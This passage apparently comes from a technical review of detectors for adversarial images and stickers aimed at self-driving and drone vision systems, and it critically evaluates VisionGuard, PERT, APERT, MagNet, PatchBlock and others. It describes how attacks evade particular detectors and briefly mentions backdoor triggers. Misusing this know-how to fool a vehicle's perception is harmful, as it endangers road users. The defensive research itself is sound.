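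The score is 0.565, which is above the threshold of 0.43 that the Pennsylvania group later used for traffic signs, so VisionGuard would flag the image at that threshold. If brightening had only moved the answer to 60%, 35% and 5%, the score would have been 0.10 and VisionGuard would have accepted the wrong label.

The original VisionGuard transformed images with JPEG compression. JPEG divides a picture into small blocks, describes each as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. Faint adversarial noise often consists of fine patterns, so even light compression can disturb it. VisionGuard mostly used a quality setting of 92 out of 100, at which few people would notice a difference.

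A threshold is valid only for the transformation it was chosen with. For one set of Carlini-Wagner images from ImageNet, Kantaros and colleagues report an average score of 0.99 with a median filter, 0.46 with JPEG at quality 75, 0.13 at quality 92 and 0.07 at quality 98. A threshold of 0.43 would be reasonable for some of these transformations but would let most attacks pass with others.

They choose the threshold from the curve of true against false positive rates, at the point closest to a perfect detector. Drawing that curve requires both adversarial and clean images. The rule also treats missed attacks and false alarms as equally bad, which is unlikely to be true in a car.

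### Digital attacks on three collections

The group tested VisionGuard on the same three collections as Xu and colleagues, using 2,000 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures. The attacks included the fast gradient method, projected gradient descent (which repeats it in small steps), a saliency-map method that changes the most influential pixels, and Carlini-Wagner. The table gives the range of AUC over several attack settings, with JPEG at quality 92:

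| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 57.1–75.9% | 76.9–84.1% | 89.7–99.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 79.8–93.7% | 89.2–93.7% | 94.5–98.7% |
| Saliency map | 71.7–91.7% | 93.9–94.2% | not run |
| Carlini-Wagner | 94.7–96.3% | 84.8–87.2% | 85.6–97.9% |

The ImageNet results are encouraging because its images are the closest in size to those a vehicle's network receives. However, the 99.8% was for a fast gradient attack that changes pixel values by a fifth of their full range, or about 51 of 255 levels, which anyone would notice. For the faintest fast gradient attack, with changes of 2 or 3 levels, the AUC was 89.7%.

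Attack strength had the opposite effect on the smaller CIFAR-10 images, where the AUC fell from 84.1% for the weakest fast gradient attack to 76.9% for the strongest. This fits the suspicion in *Feature Squeezing* about large changes, but the ImageNet results don't. Nobody seems to have a theory that predicts which attack a given transformation will break.

VisionGuard's results against other detectors are weaker than the group's summary claims, which says that it outperformed them in both detection and scalability. The group compared it with MagNet, which rebuilds the image with a trained network, and a kernel density detector, which compares the classifier's features for the image with those for its training images. On CIFAR-10, at least one of them beat VisionGuard in each of the 13 attack settings. On ImageNet, VisionGuard had little competition because the researchers gave up training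 MagNet's network after two weeks and the kernel density detector did no better than chance.

The evaluation counted an attacked picture as a positive even if the attack had failed, which makes the task harder. But it also counted a clean picture as a positive if the classifier misread it. The ImageNet classifier was right 73.4% of the time, so roughly a quarter of the clean pictures were among those that the detector was supposed to flag. Only correctly classified clean pictures could produce false positives, and those are probably the ones whose answers change least under compression. A car's passengers would still experience a stop for an unaltered but misread picture as a false alarm.

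These older results come from classifiers that assign a single label to a whole image. They support the view that faint digital attacks often fail after light compression, but they do not provide an error rate for a current vehicle.

### Stickers on real signs

The first version of VisionGuard left physical attacks to future work. For the later version, Kantaros and colleagues made AdvNet, a collection of 2,645 clean and 4,007 attacked pictures of traffic signs. They used Robust Physical Perturbations to design stickers, put them on stop, yield and "speed limit 35" signs, and photographed the signs with a smartphone from different angles and distances and in different light. The pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, the input size of the two target classifiers, LISA-CNN for American signs and GTSRB-CNN for German ones.

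The stickers often failed to produce the label the attackers wanted. LISA-CNN classified only 3.7% of the stickered stop signs as "speed limit 35", although it classified another 36.8% as "speed limit 55". GTSRB-CNN never gave the intended label and classified 44.7% of them as pedestrian crossings. Kantaros and colleagues found that small changes in a sticker's size and position affected the results, and suspect that the background did too. But the stickers did make the classifiers less accurate. LISA-CNN correctly classified 78.1% of the clean stop signs and 36.0% of the stickered ones, and GTSRB-CNN's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 21.3%. The attack would therefore be more useful to someone who only wants the car to miss a stop sign than to someone who needs a particular wrong label.

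The group then tried 14 transformations. This is a selection of the AUC results (the GTSRB-CNN column covers stop signs only):

| Transformation | LISA-CNN | GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness setting 90 | 80.0% | 93.9% |
| Brightness setting 200 (the brightest) | 89.4% | 97.8% |
| Rotation by 5 degrees | 78.2% | 90.8% |
| Rotation by 20 degrees | 71.2% | 92.6% |
| JPEG, quality 92 | 66.4% | 86.2% |
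| Shrinking the picture to 3 by 3 pixels | 27.1% | 3.4% |

JPEG compression, which worked best against faint noise, did badly against stickers on LISA-CNN. This is to be expected, because the stickers are large shapes designed to survive printing and photography, and light compression hardly changes them. Brightening worked best because it fades the black stickers, but it may not work against a coloured poster or a white sticker on a dark sign. The researchers compared the transformations on the same pictures they used to report the results, so brightening's figures of 89.43% and 97.81% are somewhat inflated. The kernel density detector reached 81.56% on LISA-CNN, measured only on the fifth of the pictures not used to train it.

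The strangest result is in the bottom row, where the AUC of 3.4% is far below chance. Shrinking the picture almost always changed the answer more for clean signs than for stickered ones. Reversing the rule to flag the pictures whose answers changed least would give an AUC of 96.6%, nearly as good as the best result in the table. A plausible explanation is that GTSRB-CNN gives much the same answer to any picture it cannot recognize, and that its answers to stickered signs were already closer to that answer. Whether adversarial images are more sensitive to transformations than clean ones therefore depends on the combination of attack, transformation and network.

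### Seventy-five frames from a moving car

For a road test, Kantaros and colleagues used videos recorded by the inventors of the sticker method. A smartphone on a car filmed stop signs from about 250 feet (76 metres) away as the car drove along a straight track at up to 20 mph. Some signs were clean, some had stickers and some had a printed poster over the whole face. Taking every tenth frame gave 33 clean and 42 attacked pictures. LISA-CNN classified all the clean pictures correctly but only two of the attacked ones.

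VisionGuard with brightening and the threshold of 0.43 flagged all 42 attacked pictures and none of the clean ones. JPEG scored 77.35% on this set and the kernel density detector 99.63%, so the set was easy for several methods.

Thirty-three clean pictures are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A detector with a true rate of 8.7% would have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 33 independent pictures, and frames from one drive are not independent. On AdvNet, which is a better guide, the same threshold flagged 80% of attacked pictures and 19% of clean ones. At 20 frames a second, that would be nearly four false alarms a second. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023) builds on VisionGuard by combining its detection results over several frames.

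The drive-by test is evidence that brightening can expose these attacks under realistic motion and distance. The detector worked on recorded frames and was not connected to a car, so the test does not show how a vehicle would have behaved.

### Time and storage

VisionGuard took 80 milliseconds to check an ImageNet picture and 17.9 milliseconds to check a small AdvNet one, on a server processor without a graphics card. Kantaros and colleagues conclude that it can check every twelfth frame from a camera running at 55 frames a second, but this seems to be an arithmetic error. At 80 milliseconds each, VisionGuard can check 12.5 frames a second, which is enough for every fifth frame from that camera, or every second frame from a camera running at 20 frames a second. A graphics processor would be faster, if the driving network did not already take up all its time.

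Checking a small picture of a single sign takes 17.9 milliseconds. A camera at 20 frames a second allows 50 milliseconds per frame, which is enough to check up to two signs if there is little else to compute.

VisionGuard needs no storage beyond the classifier. The kernel density detector needed 4.8 GB for ImageNet because it keeps features from 1.2 million training pictures, and extracting them took about 36 hours. It then checked a picture in 0.3 milliseconds, but it did not work on large pictures. If it had, its speed might well have justified the disk space in a vehicle.

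### Noise, dust and compressed pictures

Real cameras also produce imperfect pictures when there is no attack. To test whether such pictures trigger VisionGuard, Kantaros and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to clean pictures and measured how well the score could tell the noisy pictures from the clean ones. A good result here is an AUC near 50%, which means the score separates the two no better than chance. The AUCs for the three collections were 53.65%, 55.35% and 44.62%. The group concludes that random noise, such as that from dust in the camera lens, will not cause false alarms.

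The conclusion is reasonable for weak noise. But the noise lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only about 1%, and the test left out every noisy picture that the classifier got wrong. The noise had changed the classifier's answer on those pictures, so they were the most likely to set off an alarm. The AUC also averages over all thresholds, so it could hide a small group of noisy pictures with very high scores.

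The test with Gaussian noise does not settle how the detector would respond to dust, because dust affects an image differently. Gaussian noise changes every pixel a little, independently of its neighbours. A speck on the lens is out of focus and smoothly darkens a whole area, much like the dots on an adversarial lens sticker. JPEG compression would probably leave such a spot almost unchanged, in which case the detector would not flag it, but a brightness change could interact with the spot in ways that nobody has measured.

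Ordinary compression can make attacked pictures harder to distinguish from genuine ones. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) applies a median filter and compares the answers of networks that judge whether a picture is fake. On the network that an attack targeted, attacked pictures stood out clearly from clean fakes, but the difference collapsed when they were compared with genuine pictures saved as JPEGs at quality 80. Deepfake detection is very different from driving, and each group contained only 100 pictures. But many vehicle cameras also compress their images, so a developer should set the threshold using pictures from the vehicle's own camera rather than a clean research dataset.

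### What "attack-agnostic" can mean

Kantaros and colleagues call VisionGuard attack-agnostic, which is true in a narrow sense. No part of the method learns from examples of attacks, and the same JPEG setting gave useful results against every digital attack they ran on ImageNet. The detector by Sahu and colleagues is not attack-agnostic in this sense, because it was trained on three known attacks.

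However, the best transformation depended on the attack. JPEG compression worked best for detecting faint noise and brightening for stickers, but a car's designers cannot know in advance which of the two it will meet. The group also used attacked images to choose the threshold, which builds in more knowledge of the attack. Xu and colleagues avoided this by using only clean images.

The obvious remedy is to apply both transformations and raise an alarm if either changes the answer. This takes three passes through the network instead of two and increases false alarms. If each transformation wrongly flags 5% of clean images and these errors are independent, the pair wrongly flags 9.75%. To get back to 5%, the designer has to raise the thresholds, which makes the detector miss more attacks.

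Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, compared transformations that alter pixel values, such as noise, smoothing and compression, with ones that move pixels, such as rotation, shearing and scaling. They conclude that no single transformation reliably detects every kind of attack. Earlier results in their review also suggested this. The developers of a rotation-based detector claimed nearly 99% accuracy against Carlini-Wagner attacks, while Kantaros and colleagues found that rotation worked so poorly against digital attacks that they left out the figures. The two detectors differ in more than the transformation they use, because the rotation-based one trains a network on the answers to many rotated copies of an image.

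Liu and colleagues propose AdvJudge, a network that takes the scores from nine transformations and learns which to rely on. They report that it detects significantly more attacks than any single transformation. But it learns from adversarial pictures, 480 from each of three digital attacks, so it has the dependence on known attacks that VisionGuard was meant to avoid. It also needs ten passes through the classifier for each picture.

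### Detectors since VisionGuard

Later methods mostly change what they compare. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) describes ADDITION, which adds random noise to the image, removes it with a denoising step and checks whether the prediction stays the same. ADDITION is close to the original method, and the paper notes that it misses some adversarial changes.

BEYOND compares features instead of final answers. *GraphRectify* (2026) describes it as comparing an image with several altered versions, using a network that learned its features without labels. *FlowPure* (2025) uses BEYOND as its main point of comparison because BEYOND consistently outperforms earlier detectors. Its drawback is the size of the extra network. In a comparison by *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), BEYOND added 11.91 times as many weights as the classifier it protected. That classifier, ResNet-110, is small, so the ratio would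 probably be lower for a large driving network, but the extra weights would still be a burden on a drone with little memory.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) passes the original picture and three weakly transformed copies through the image-reading part of a vision-language model, then gives the results to a small classifier. It reports a consistently high AUC and a more stable signal than the model's own confidence. The time measurements come from an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Small drone computers are far slower, and often too slow for even a second pass. A variant of the detector that needs less computation processes only the original picture, so it does not measure stability under transformation.

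*AEGIS* (2026) objects that most of these detectors measure how much an answer changes but not whether it makes sense in the scene. They can therefore miss an attack that produces a stable and meaningful wrong answer, such as the printed instructions that mislead vision-language models.

### Masks and a guarantee

Transformations can also support a proof, at least for patches. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes detectors that blank out one part of the picture at a time. The designer assumes a maximum patch size and chooses masks so that at least one completely covers any patch of that size, wherever it lies. The detector classifies every masked copy and raises an alarm if any label differs from the label for the whole picture.

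Suppose that every masked copy of a clean picture x gets the label "stop". An attacker then adds a patch and turns it into x*. Some mask M covers the patch, and since it removes every pixel that the attacker changed,

x* with M applied = x with M applied

When a mask covers the patch on a stop sign, the classifier still labels that copy of the image "stop". If the patch makes the classifier label the unmasked image "speed limit", the two labels disagree and the detector raises an alarm. Knowing the masks does not help the attacker, because the patch can't affect the label of a copy in which it is covered.

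The guarantee covers only clean pictures whose masked copies all give the same answer, and only patches within the assumed size. The method also needs many passes through the model. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with patches of up to 32 by 32 and masks of 64 by 64, neighbouring masks can be at most 33 pixels apart. That requires six positions in each direction, or 36 masks, and the original picture brings the total to 37 passes. At 10 milliseconds each, they take 370 milliseconds, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels more than 5 metres.

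### Pictures with several objects

Nearly all of these detectors protect classifiers that give each image one label. Chai and colleagues' weighted average precision is still one of the few measures designed for finding attacks on object detectors. *AutoDetect* (2025), on object detection for military use, found that most defences against patches change the object detector, remove the patch or certify the result. It names just one recent method, TRACE, that only raises an alarm.

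*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) introduced TRACE, which looks for backdoor triggers, patterns that work because somebody tampered with the network during training. This is a somewhat different problem from detecting adversarial patches, which work on untampered networks. TRACE compares the object detector's output across varied transformations of the image. It needs no access to the weights and did well on 63 tampered models. Its developers concede that the transformations take time and that the method relies on additional public images.

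*Cumulative Consensus Score* (2025) compares boxes for a purpose unrelated to attacks, which is to judge how good an object detector is on unlabelled pictures. It changes the apparent weather or lighting in a picture several times, without moving anything, and measures how much the boxes from the different copies overlap. In principle a vehicle could monitor this overlap for signs of an attack, but a low value might just as well be caused by fog or a mediocre network. A patch that hides a cyclist in every copy could also go unnoticed, because the cyclist would have no boxes to compare and the remaining boxes could agree perfectly.

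*DisPatch* (2025) uses a diffusion model to regenerate the image and neutralize the adversarial patch. This gives the vehicle a usable image, whereas VisionGuard would give it only a warning.

The most realistic recent test is of a detector that compares answers without transforming the image. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) relies on the fact that a driving system often runs several vision tasks on the same picture. One network might draw boxes around objects while another outlines them pixel by pixel. If only one of them finds a stop sign, one of them is wrong. The researchers printed a stop sign with a pattern computed against the box-drawing network and drove towards it from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres the box-drawing network missed the sign, the outlining network still found it, and the detector recorded an attack. The test covered only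 one sign and one pattern, which targeted only one of the two networks. But the detector ran on a medium-performance processor in the car, caught the attack at distances from which a car at 30 mph could still have stopped, and reused answers that the driving system may need anyway.

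## Detectors that look for noise patterns and patches

VisionGuard and similar detectors change the image slightly and compare the network's outputs before and after. Other detectors look for traces of the attack in the pixels or in the features the network computes from them. Faint noise spreads over the whole image while a patch occupies one part, so researchers have mostly built separate detectors for each.

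### Distance from familiar images

An adversarial image gets the wrong label, so it should look unusual among the images that normally get that label. The kernel density detector measures how unusual it is. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) makes the comparison in the classifier's last hidden layer, just before the scores. At that layer, the network has reduced the image x to a list of features, φ(x), and the features of images with the same label tend to lie close together.

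The detector stores the features of every training image beforehand. When a new image arrives and the classifier gives it the label t, the detector computes

K(x) = Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ), summed over the training images xᵢ with label t

The double bars denote the distance between two lists of features, and σ sets how quickly a stored image's influence falls with distance. Suppose σ is 1 and the detector has stored three stop signs. A clean stop sign at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 from them gets a density of 0.78 + 0.37 + 0.02 = 1.17. An adversarial image with the same label, at distances of 2, 2.5 and 3, gets only 0.02. The detector flags images whose density falls below a threshold.

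Feinman and colleagues followed an attack on handwritten digits step by step. The density under the true label fell while the density under the wrong label rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the classifier changed its prediction. The detector therefore has to catch images that have moved towards the wrong group but are still outside it, and it will miss an image that gets very close to that group.

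For such cases they add a second measure, uncertainty. They run the network 50 times with randomly chosen nodes switched off (dropout) and measure how much the answers vary. Each measure can catch attacks that the other misses. One attack, which kept altering images well after the network misclassified them, raised the uncertainty of only 4.0% of CIFAR-10 images but lowered the density of 98.8%.

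Together, the two measures reached an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on photographs of house numbers. The images counted as clean included some with random noise as strong as the attack, which makes the result more relevant to real cameras. The lowest AUC was 72.2%, against the fast gradient method on CIFAR-10.

Each of Feinman and colleagues' measures is oblivious to the attack, but the program that combines them learned how to weigh them from examples of the same attacks it later had to detect. Their description of the whole method as oblivious is therefore too broad. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that the uncertainty measure needs a network with dropout, which drastically limits its use.

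### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder is a network that squeezes an image into a much shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. If it has trained only on clean images, it should rebuild clean images well and adversarial ones badly, because the short list has no room for unfamiliar noise. The usual measure is the mean squared error,

error = average of (x − x̂)² over all pixel values

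where x̂ is the rebuilt image.

MagNet, which Meng and Chen published in 2017, rebuilds each image with an autoencoder and flags images with a large reconstruction error. Harmful noise may cause only a small error, so MagNet can also compare the classifier's outputs for the original and rebuilt images. Images that pass these checks go through an autoencoder before classification to remove any noise the checks missed. Training an autoencoder to rebuild large, varied images well is difficult, as Kantaros and colleagues found with ImageNet.

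Road scenes vary less than ImageNet images. *Reconstruction-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) uses an autoencoder to detect attacks on DAVE-2, an Nvidia network that computes a steering angle from the front camera's picture. DAVE-2 has no labels or softmax output for a detector to compare, but an autoencoder needs only the picture. The detector flags a frame if its reconstruction error exceeds 0.035. The paper reports a true positive rate of 93% against three attacks that use the network's outputs but not its weights.

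The paper also defines a "false detection rate", which measures missed attacks rather than false positives. It counts adversarial frames that pass the detector and shift the steering by more than a set amount.

The threshold also seems too high for faint noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, an error of 0.035 means that the rebuilt image is typically off by 0.19 per value, or 48 of 255 brightness levels. An attack that changes every value by 8 levels adds only about 0.001 to the error, even if the autoencoder removes all the noise, so it would push a frame over the threshold only if the clean frame's error was already very close to it. *Reconstruction-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* nevertheless concludes that autoencoders can detect any type of perturbation attack, a much broader claim than tests with a few attacks can support.

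### A small network inside the classifier

A developer can train a network to recognise attacks instead of choosing a measure by hand. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues did this at the car supplier Bosch in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). They trained a classifier as usual and froze its weights. They made an adversarial version of every training image, then trained a small network to distinguish the original images from the adversarial ones using the features in one of the classifier's layers. The classifier already computes these features, so the detector adds little computation per frame.

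On CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 90% accurate against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 10%. Half of the test images were clean, so guessing would score 50%. A middle layer worked best for most attacks, probably because its features are fairly abstract but still show where in the image they occur.

The detector's weakness is that it depends on the attacks it was trained on. Metzen and colleagues tested this on larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the detector's accuracy for selected attacks. The iterative attack repeats the fast gradient method in small steps and can limit either the change to each pixel value or the total change. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign a different label.

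| Attack in the test | Trained on fast gradient | Trained on iterative, limit per value | Trained on iterative, limit on total | Trained on DeepFool, limit per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 89% | 88% | 63% | 89% |
| Iterative, limit per value | 84% | 87% | 61% | 89% |
| Iterative, limit on total | 66% | 74% | 90% | 87% |
| DeepFool, limit per value | 80% | 83% | 69% | 91% |

DeepFool looks like the best attack to train on for this dataset, since the detector trained on it did well against every attack. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool transferred poorly to other attacks, and those trained on the iterative attack did better. A carmaker could not have predicted from one dataset which training attack would work on the other.

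Training can also fail outright. When the ImageNet detector was trained on the weakest version of the iterative attack that limits the total change, it did no better than guessing against that attack. A detector trained on a version three times as strong detected the weak one with 78% accuracy, which shows that the weak attack left a trace the first detector had not learned to detect.

### Noise along the least important components

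Yadav, Mundra and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient detection of adversarial images*, consider attackers who alter image data between a vehicle's camera and the classifier. Their detector, PERT, compares the classifier's outputs as VisionGuard does, but first uses clean images to learn where faint noise is likely to be hidden.

It uses principal component analysis, which finds the pattern along which a collection of images varies most, then the pattern that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so there are 3,072 patterns, called components. Every image is a weighted sum of them:

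x = a₁Φ₁ + a₂Φ₂ + … + a₃₀₇₂Φ₃₀₇₂

The first few components Φ account for most of the variation. The last ones carry fine detail that people hardly notice, and earlier research had found that adversarial noise mostly lies there. PERT adds random numbers to the last 1,000 weights, rebuilds the image and classifies it again. If the label changes, PERT raises an alarm. If not, it tries again with new random numbers, up to a set number of copies. Many attacks stop soon after they change the classifier's answer, so a small change to the image has a fair chance of changing the answer again.

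| Copies per image | Clean images flagged | Fast gradient | Projected gradient descent | L-BFGS | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2% | 50.0% | 55.0% | 89.2% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 63.5% | 65.1% | 92.5% | 98.2% |
| 25 | 1.9% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 95.0% | 100% |

(L-BFGS is an early attack that, like Carlini-Wagner, searches for a very small change.) These figures are not very stable. In another test with ten copies and the same settings, Yadav and colleagues report 69.4% for the fast gradient method and 61.0% for projected gradient descent. At 20 frames a second, a false positive rate of 1.9% would cause a false alarm about every 2.6 seconds.

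On CIFAR-10, fast gradient images were harder to detect than Carlini-Wagner images for PERT, Feinman and colleagues' detector, and Xu and colleagues' squeezers. For Metzen and colleagues' trained network, however, fast gradient images were the easiest to detect relative to the damage they did, and DeepFool's very small changes were the hardest. It might therefore help to combine a trained detector with one that tests how easily the classifier's answer changes.

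PERT is slow because it can clear an image only after trying all 25 copies, and nearly every frame that a vehicle records is clean. Yadav and colleagues' faster version, APERT, stops once it has enough evidence. For each copy j it computes a number qⱼ between 0 and 1 that grows with the difference between the classifier's two answers, and after k copies it forms the ratio

(q₁ · q₂ · … · qₖ) / ((1 − q₁) · (1 − q₂) · … · (1 − qₖ))

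APERT flags the image if the ratio rises above an upper threshold and clears it if the ratio falls below a lower one. Between the thresholds, it tries another copy. It also flags the image immediately if the label changes. On average, it needed 2.4 to 3.4 copies to clear a clean image. It caught 84% to 98% of attacks, with false positive rates of 4.5% to 5.9%.

The average time per image fell from between 4.1 and 4.8 seconds to between 0.6 and 0.7 seconds on a basic server processor. A graphics processor would be much faster, but at 0.6 seconds per image, a car moving at 15 metres per second would travel 9 metres before the detector finished checking one frame. APERT is also less general than PERT, because it learns its two thresholds from a mixture of clean and attacked images, while PERT needs only clean ones.

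### What a detector learns before the first drive

| Detector | Learned or stored beforehand | Learns from attacked images | Needs an update when the driving network changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Features of all training images | Only when combined with uncertainty | Yes |
| Reconstruction error | Autoencoder and threshold | No | No |
| Metzen and colleagues' network | Weights of the small network | Yes | Yes |
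| PERT | Components of the training images | No | No |
| APERT | The same components and two thresholds | Yes | Probably, for the thresholds |

A detector that learns what clean images look like may flag an unfamiliar road as an attack. An autoencoder trained on dry Californian streets will probably reconstruct a snowy road badly, and the error may exceed the threshold in every frame until the snow ends. The kernel density detector has the same problem with types of road sign missing from its training images. These alarms have some use, since the driving network may be unreliable in the same conditions, but false attack warnings in every snowfall would make a car hard to sell.

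Training on attacks creates a different risk. A small network like Metzen and colleagues' learns to distinguish clean images from attacked ones in its training set, but that training doesn't determine its output for features that resemble neither. On an unfamiliar road, it might miss attacks without raising any false alarms.

It is hard to say how serious these problems are, because the tests by Feinman, Metzen, Yadav and their colleagues all used test images from the same collections as the training images. A developer would learn much more from a test with a different town, season or camera than from another attack on CIFAR-10.

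Frame size is another obstacle for PERT. A colour frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels has about 2.8 million values. Standard principal component analysis would need a table with an entry for every pair of values, or about 7.6 trillion in total. In a vehicle, PERT would therefore have to work on small crops, such as individual signs, or on heavily reduced frames.

### Finding the patch

A patch detector can locate the patch within an image, so the rest of the image may remain usable. *Segment and Complete*, which Liu, Levine and colleagues published in 2022, first uses a network trained on patches to mark every pixel as patch or background. Because the network may miss part of the patch, a second step completes the shape, assuming for example that the patch is square. In that case, it finds every square that matches the marked pixels to within a set tolerance. The program then blacks out all of these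 squares and passes the image to the object detector.

Suppose the patch measures 50 by 50 pixels and the network finds 2,200 of its 2,500 pixels. If the tolerance is 400 pixels, the true square is among the candidates, and the mask covers the 300 pixels that the network missed. But the mask may also cover some of the area around the patch. If the patch is on a small sign, that area may include the part of the sign that the object detector needs.

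An attacker can make a patch less conspicuous by designing it to look like a flower, an animal or a cartoon. NAPGuard, a detector from 2024, is designed to find such natural-looking patches and draw boxes around them. It separates the features that make a patch effective from those that make it look natural. Training pushes the network towards the first kind, so that it doesn't simply learn what the training patches depict, and during detection another component suppresses the second kind. NAPGuard learns from examples of patches and relies on future patches having the same harmful features.

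### PatchBlock on small computers

Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed PatchBlock for devices such as robots and surveillance cameras. It compares each part of an image with other parts of the same image, which is an advantage on unfamiliar roads, and it does not need training on patches.

In the first step, a moving window divides the image into overlapping pieces. Windows of 50 pixels gave the best balance between speed and accuracy. The program then measures how much the pixel values in each window reveal about those in the neighbouring windows. This is their mutual information:

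I = Σ p(a, b) · ln( p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ), summed over all pairs of values a and b

Here p(a, b) is how often values a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs at all. If half the pixels are dark and half are light, the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69, when neighbours always match and 0 when they are unrelated. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found unusually high values where a window overlapped a patch. An earlier version compared each window with the whole image, and comparing only neighbours cut this step from about 250 to 60 milliseconds on a laptop.

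In the second step, an isolation forest searches for outliers. It consists of many decision trees that repeatedly divide the windows into two groups by some measured value. An unusual window ends up alone after fewer divisions than an ordinary one. Standard isolation forests choose the dividing points at random, but PatchBlock chooses points that separate the groups well, so it needs fewer divisions.

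The third step weakens the most unusual windows. PatchBlock uses singular value decomposition to split each one into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by importance. It keeps enough of the top patterns to retain 85% to 90% of the information, discards the rest and puts the simplified window back into the image.

The main test used ImageNet pictures and the Google Adversarial Patch, a well-known pattern that draws a classifier to a wrong label. These are the results on the laptop:

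| Classifier | Clean images | With patch | With patch and PatchBlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 75.4% | 0.5% | 62.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.5% | 3.0% | 68.7% |
| ViT-16 | 83.9% | 0.0% | 77.9% |

The abstract describes PatchBlock as recovering up to 77% of model accuracy. That figure is ViT-16's accuracy on attacked images (77.9%), which is about 93% of its accuracy on clean ones. On ResNet-50, PatchBlock slightly outperformed seven other defences, but the two closest, at 67.1% and 66.2%, came from the same research group.

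In a test with patches that hide people from the object detector YOLOv4, the score on the INRIA collection rose from 14.28% to 92.86%. Those figures match 2 out of 14 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have involved very few people. The table of results does not give any network's accuracy on clean images with PatchBlock switched on, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues state that the loss is minimal. Clean accuracy matters because the algorithm, as they describe it, always simplifies the highest-ranked share of windows and so changes part of every image, including clean ones.

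PatchBlock is light only in comparison with similar defences:

| Computer | PatchBlock, classification | Classifier alone | PatchBlock, person detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.07 s | 0.01–0.02 s | 0.32–0.33 s |
| Jetson Orin | 0.20–0.21 s | 0.05–0.09 s | 0.76–0.78 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 0.32 s | 0.07–0.11 s | 1.35–1.38 s |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest processing images in batches of two to four, because PatchBlock takes two to four times as long as the classifier, though on the laptop it took up to 5.5 times as long. Even with batches, a car at 15 metres per second would travel more than 20 metres while PatchBlock prepared one image for person detection on the Orin Nano.

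PatchBlock used 15.83 joules per batch, compared with 20.57 for ODDR, an earlier method from the same group, and 48.87 for Jedi, which looks for areas of unusually high entropy. The reported times were 0.317, 0.431 and 1.133 seconds per image, respectively. If a batch contains four images, PatchBlock needs about 4 joules per image, so processing 20 images a second would take about 80 watts. The power measurements come from the laptop, and a drone computer's would differ, but the Orin Nano's total power budget in the earlier drone tests was 15 watts.

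### Ten patches and three kinds of noise

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested how well detectors recognise patches they were not trained on. They took 4,000 clean pictures from ImageNet and COCO and added ten ready-made patches to pictures from the same collections. To imitate poor camera images, they added three kinds of random noise to the test pictures. Their detectors take features from a large image network and pass them to a simple standard classifier, which decides whether the picture contains a patch but does not locate it.

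When the same patch appeared in training and testing, the best combination was 99.3% accurate on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet. Kumar and Agarwal warn that "such high accuracy can provide a false sense of security", because nobody can predict which patches attackers will use. They then trained each detector on one patch and tested it on the other nine:

| Test for the best detector | COCO | ImageNet |
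|---|---|---|
| Unseen patches | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Unseen patches and noise | about 74% | about 71% |

The combination that best detected familiar patches used features from VGG16, an older convolutional network, while the best one for unseen patches used features from a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of a picture to each other. A developer who chose a detector by its score on familiar patches would therefore have missed the best one for unseen patches.

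Results also depended on the training patch, ranging from 73% to 86% on COCO. Training on a single patch is a hard test, and a carmaker would presumably train on all ten. Still, an attacker can compute a new patch whenever a detector has been trained on the old ones.

Noise made the patches more effective as well as harder to detect. ResNet-50 gave the attacker's label for 7.0% of pictures with a patch, and for 28% to 30% when the pictures were also noisy. Camera images are noisier at night, so a camera may be easier to attack then and its detector may be less reliable. The study used still pictures with patches inserted by software, so it can't show how large this effect would be on a road.

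### Stickers, advertisements and QR codes

Detectors built for faint noise can miss a large sticker because they average over too much of the image. A 30 by 30 pixel sign covers about 0.1% of a 1,280 by 720 frame. Even if an autoencoder got every pixel value on the sign wrong by half the full range, the error for the whole frame would rise by only 0.0002, which is tiny compared with a threshold of 0.035. Computing the error separately for each small area would help, but each area checked would add another chance of a false alarm.

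PERT is likely to have trouble with stickers for another reason. A black rectangle on a sign is a coarse shape, so most of it lies in the leading components, which PERT leaves alone. Yadav and colleagues did not test stickers, and neither did Metzen and colleagues, whose small network was trained only on faint noise.

The kernel density detector is a partial exception, since it did fairly well on Kantaros and colleagues' stickered signs. It responds to the features the classifier computes, so it can react to a sticker's effect on them without recognising the sticker's shape.

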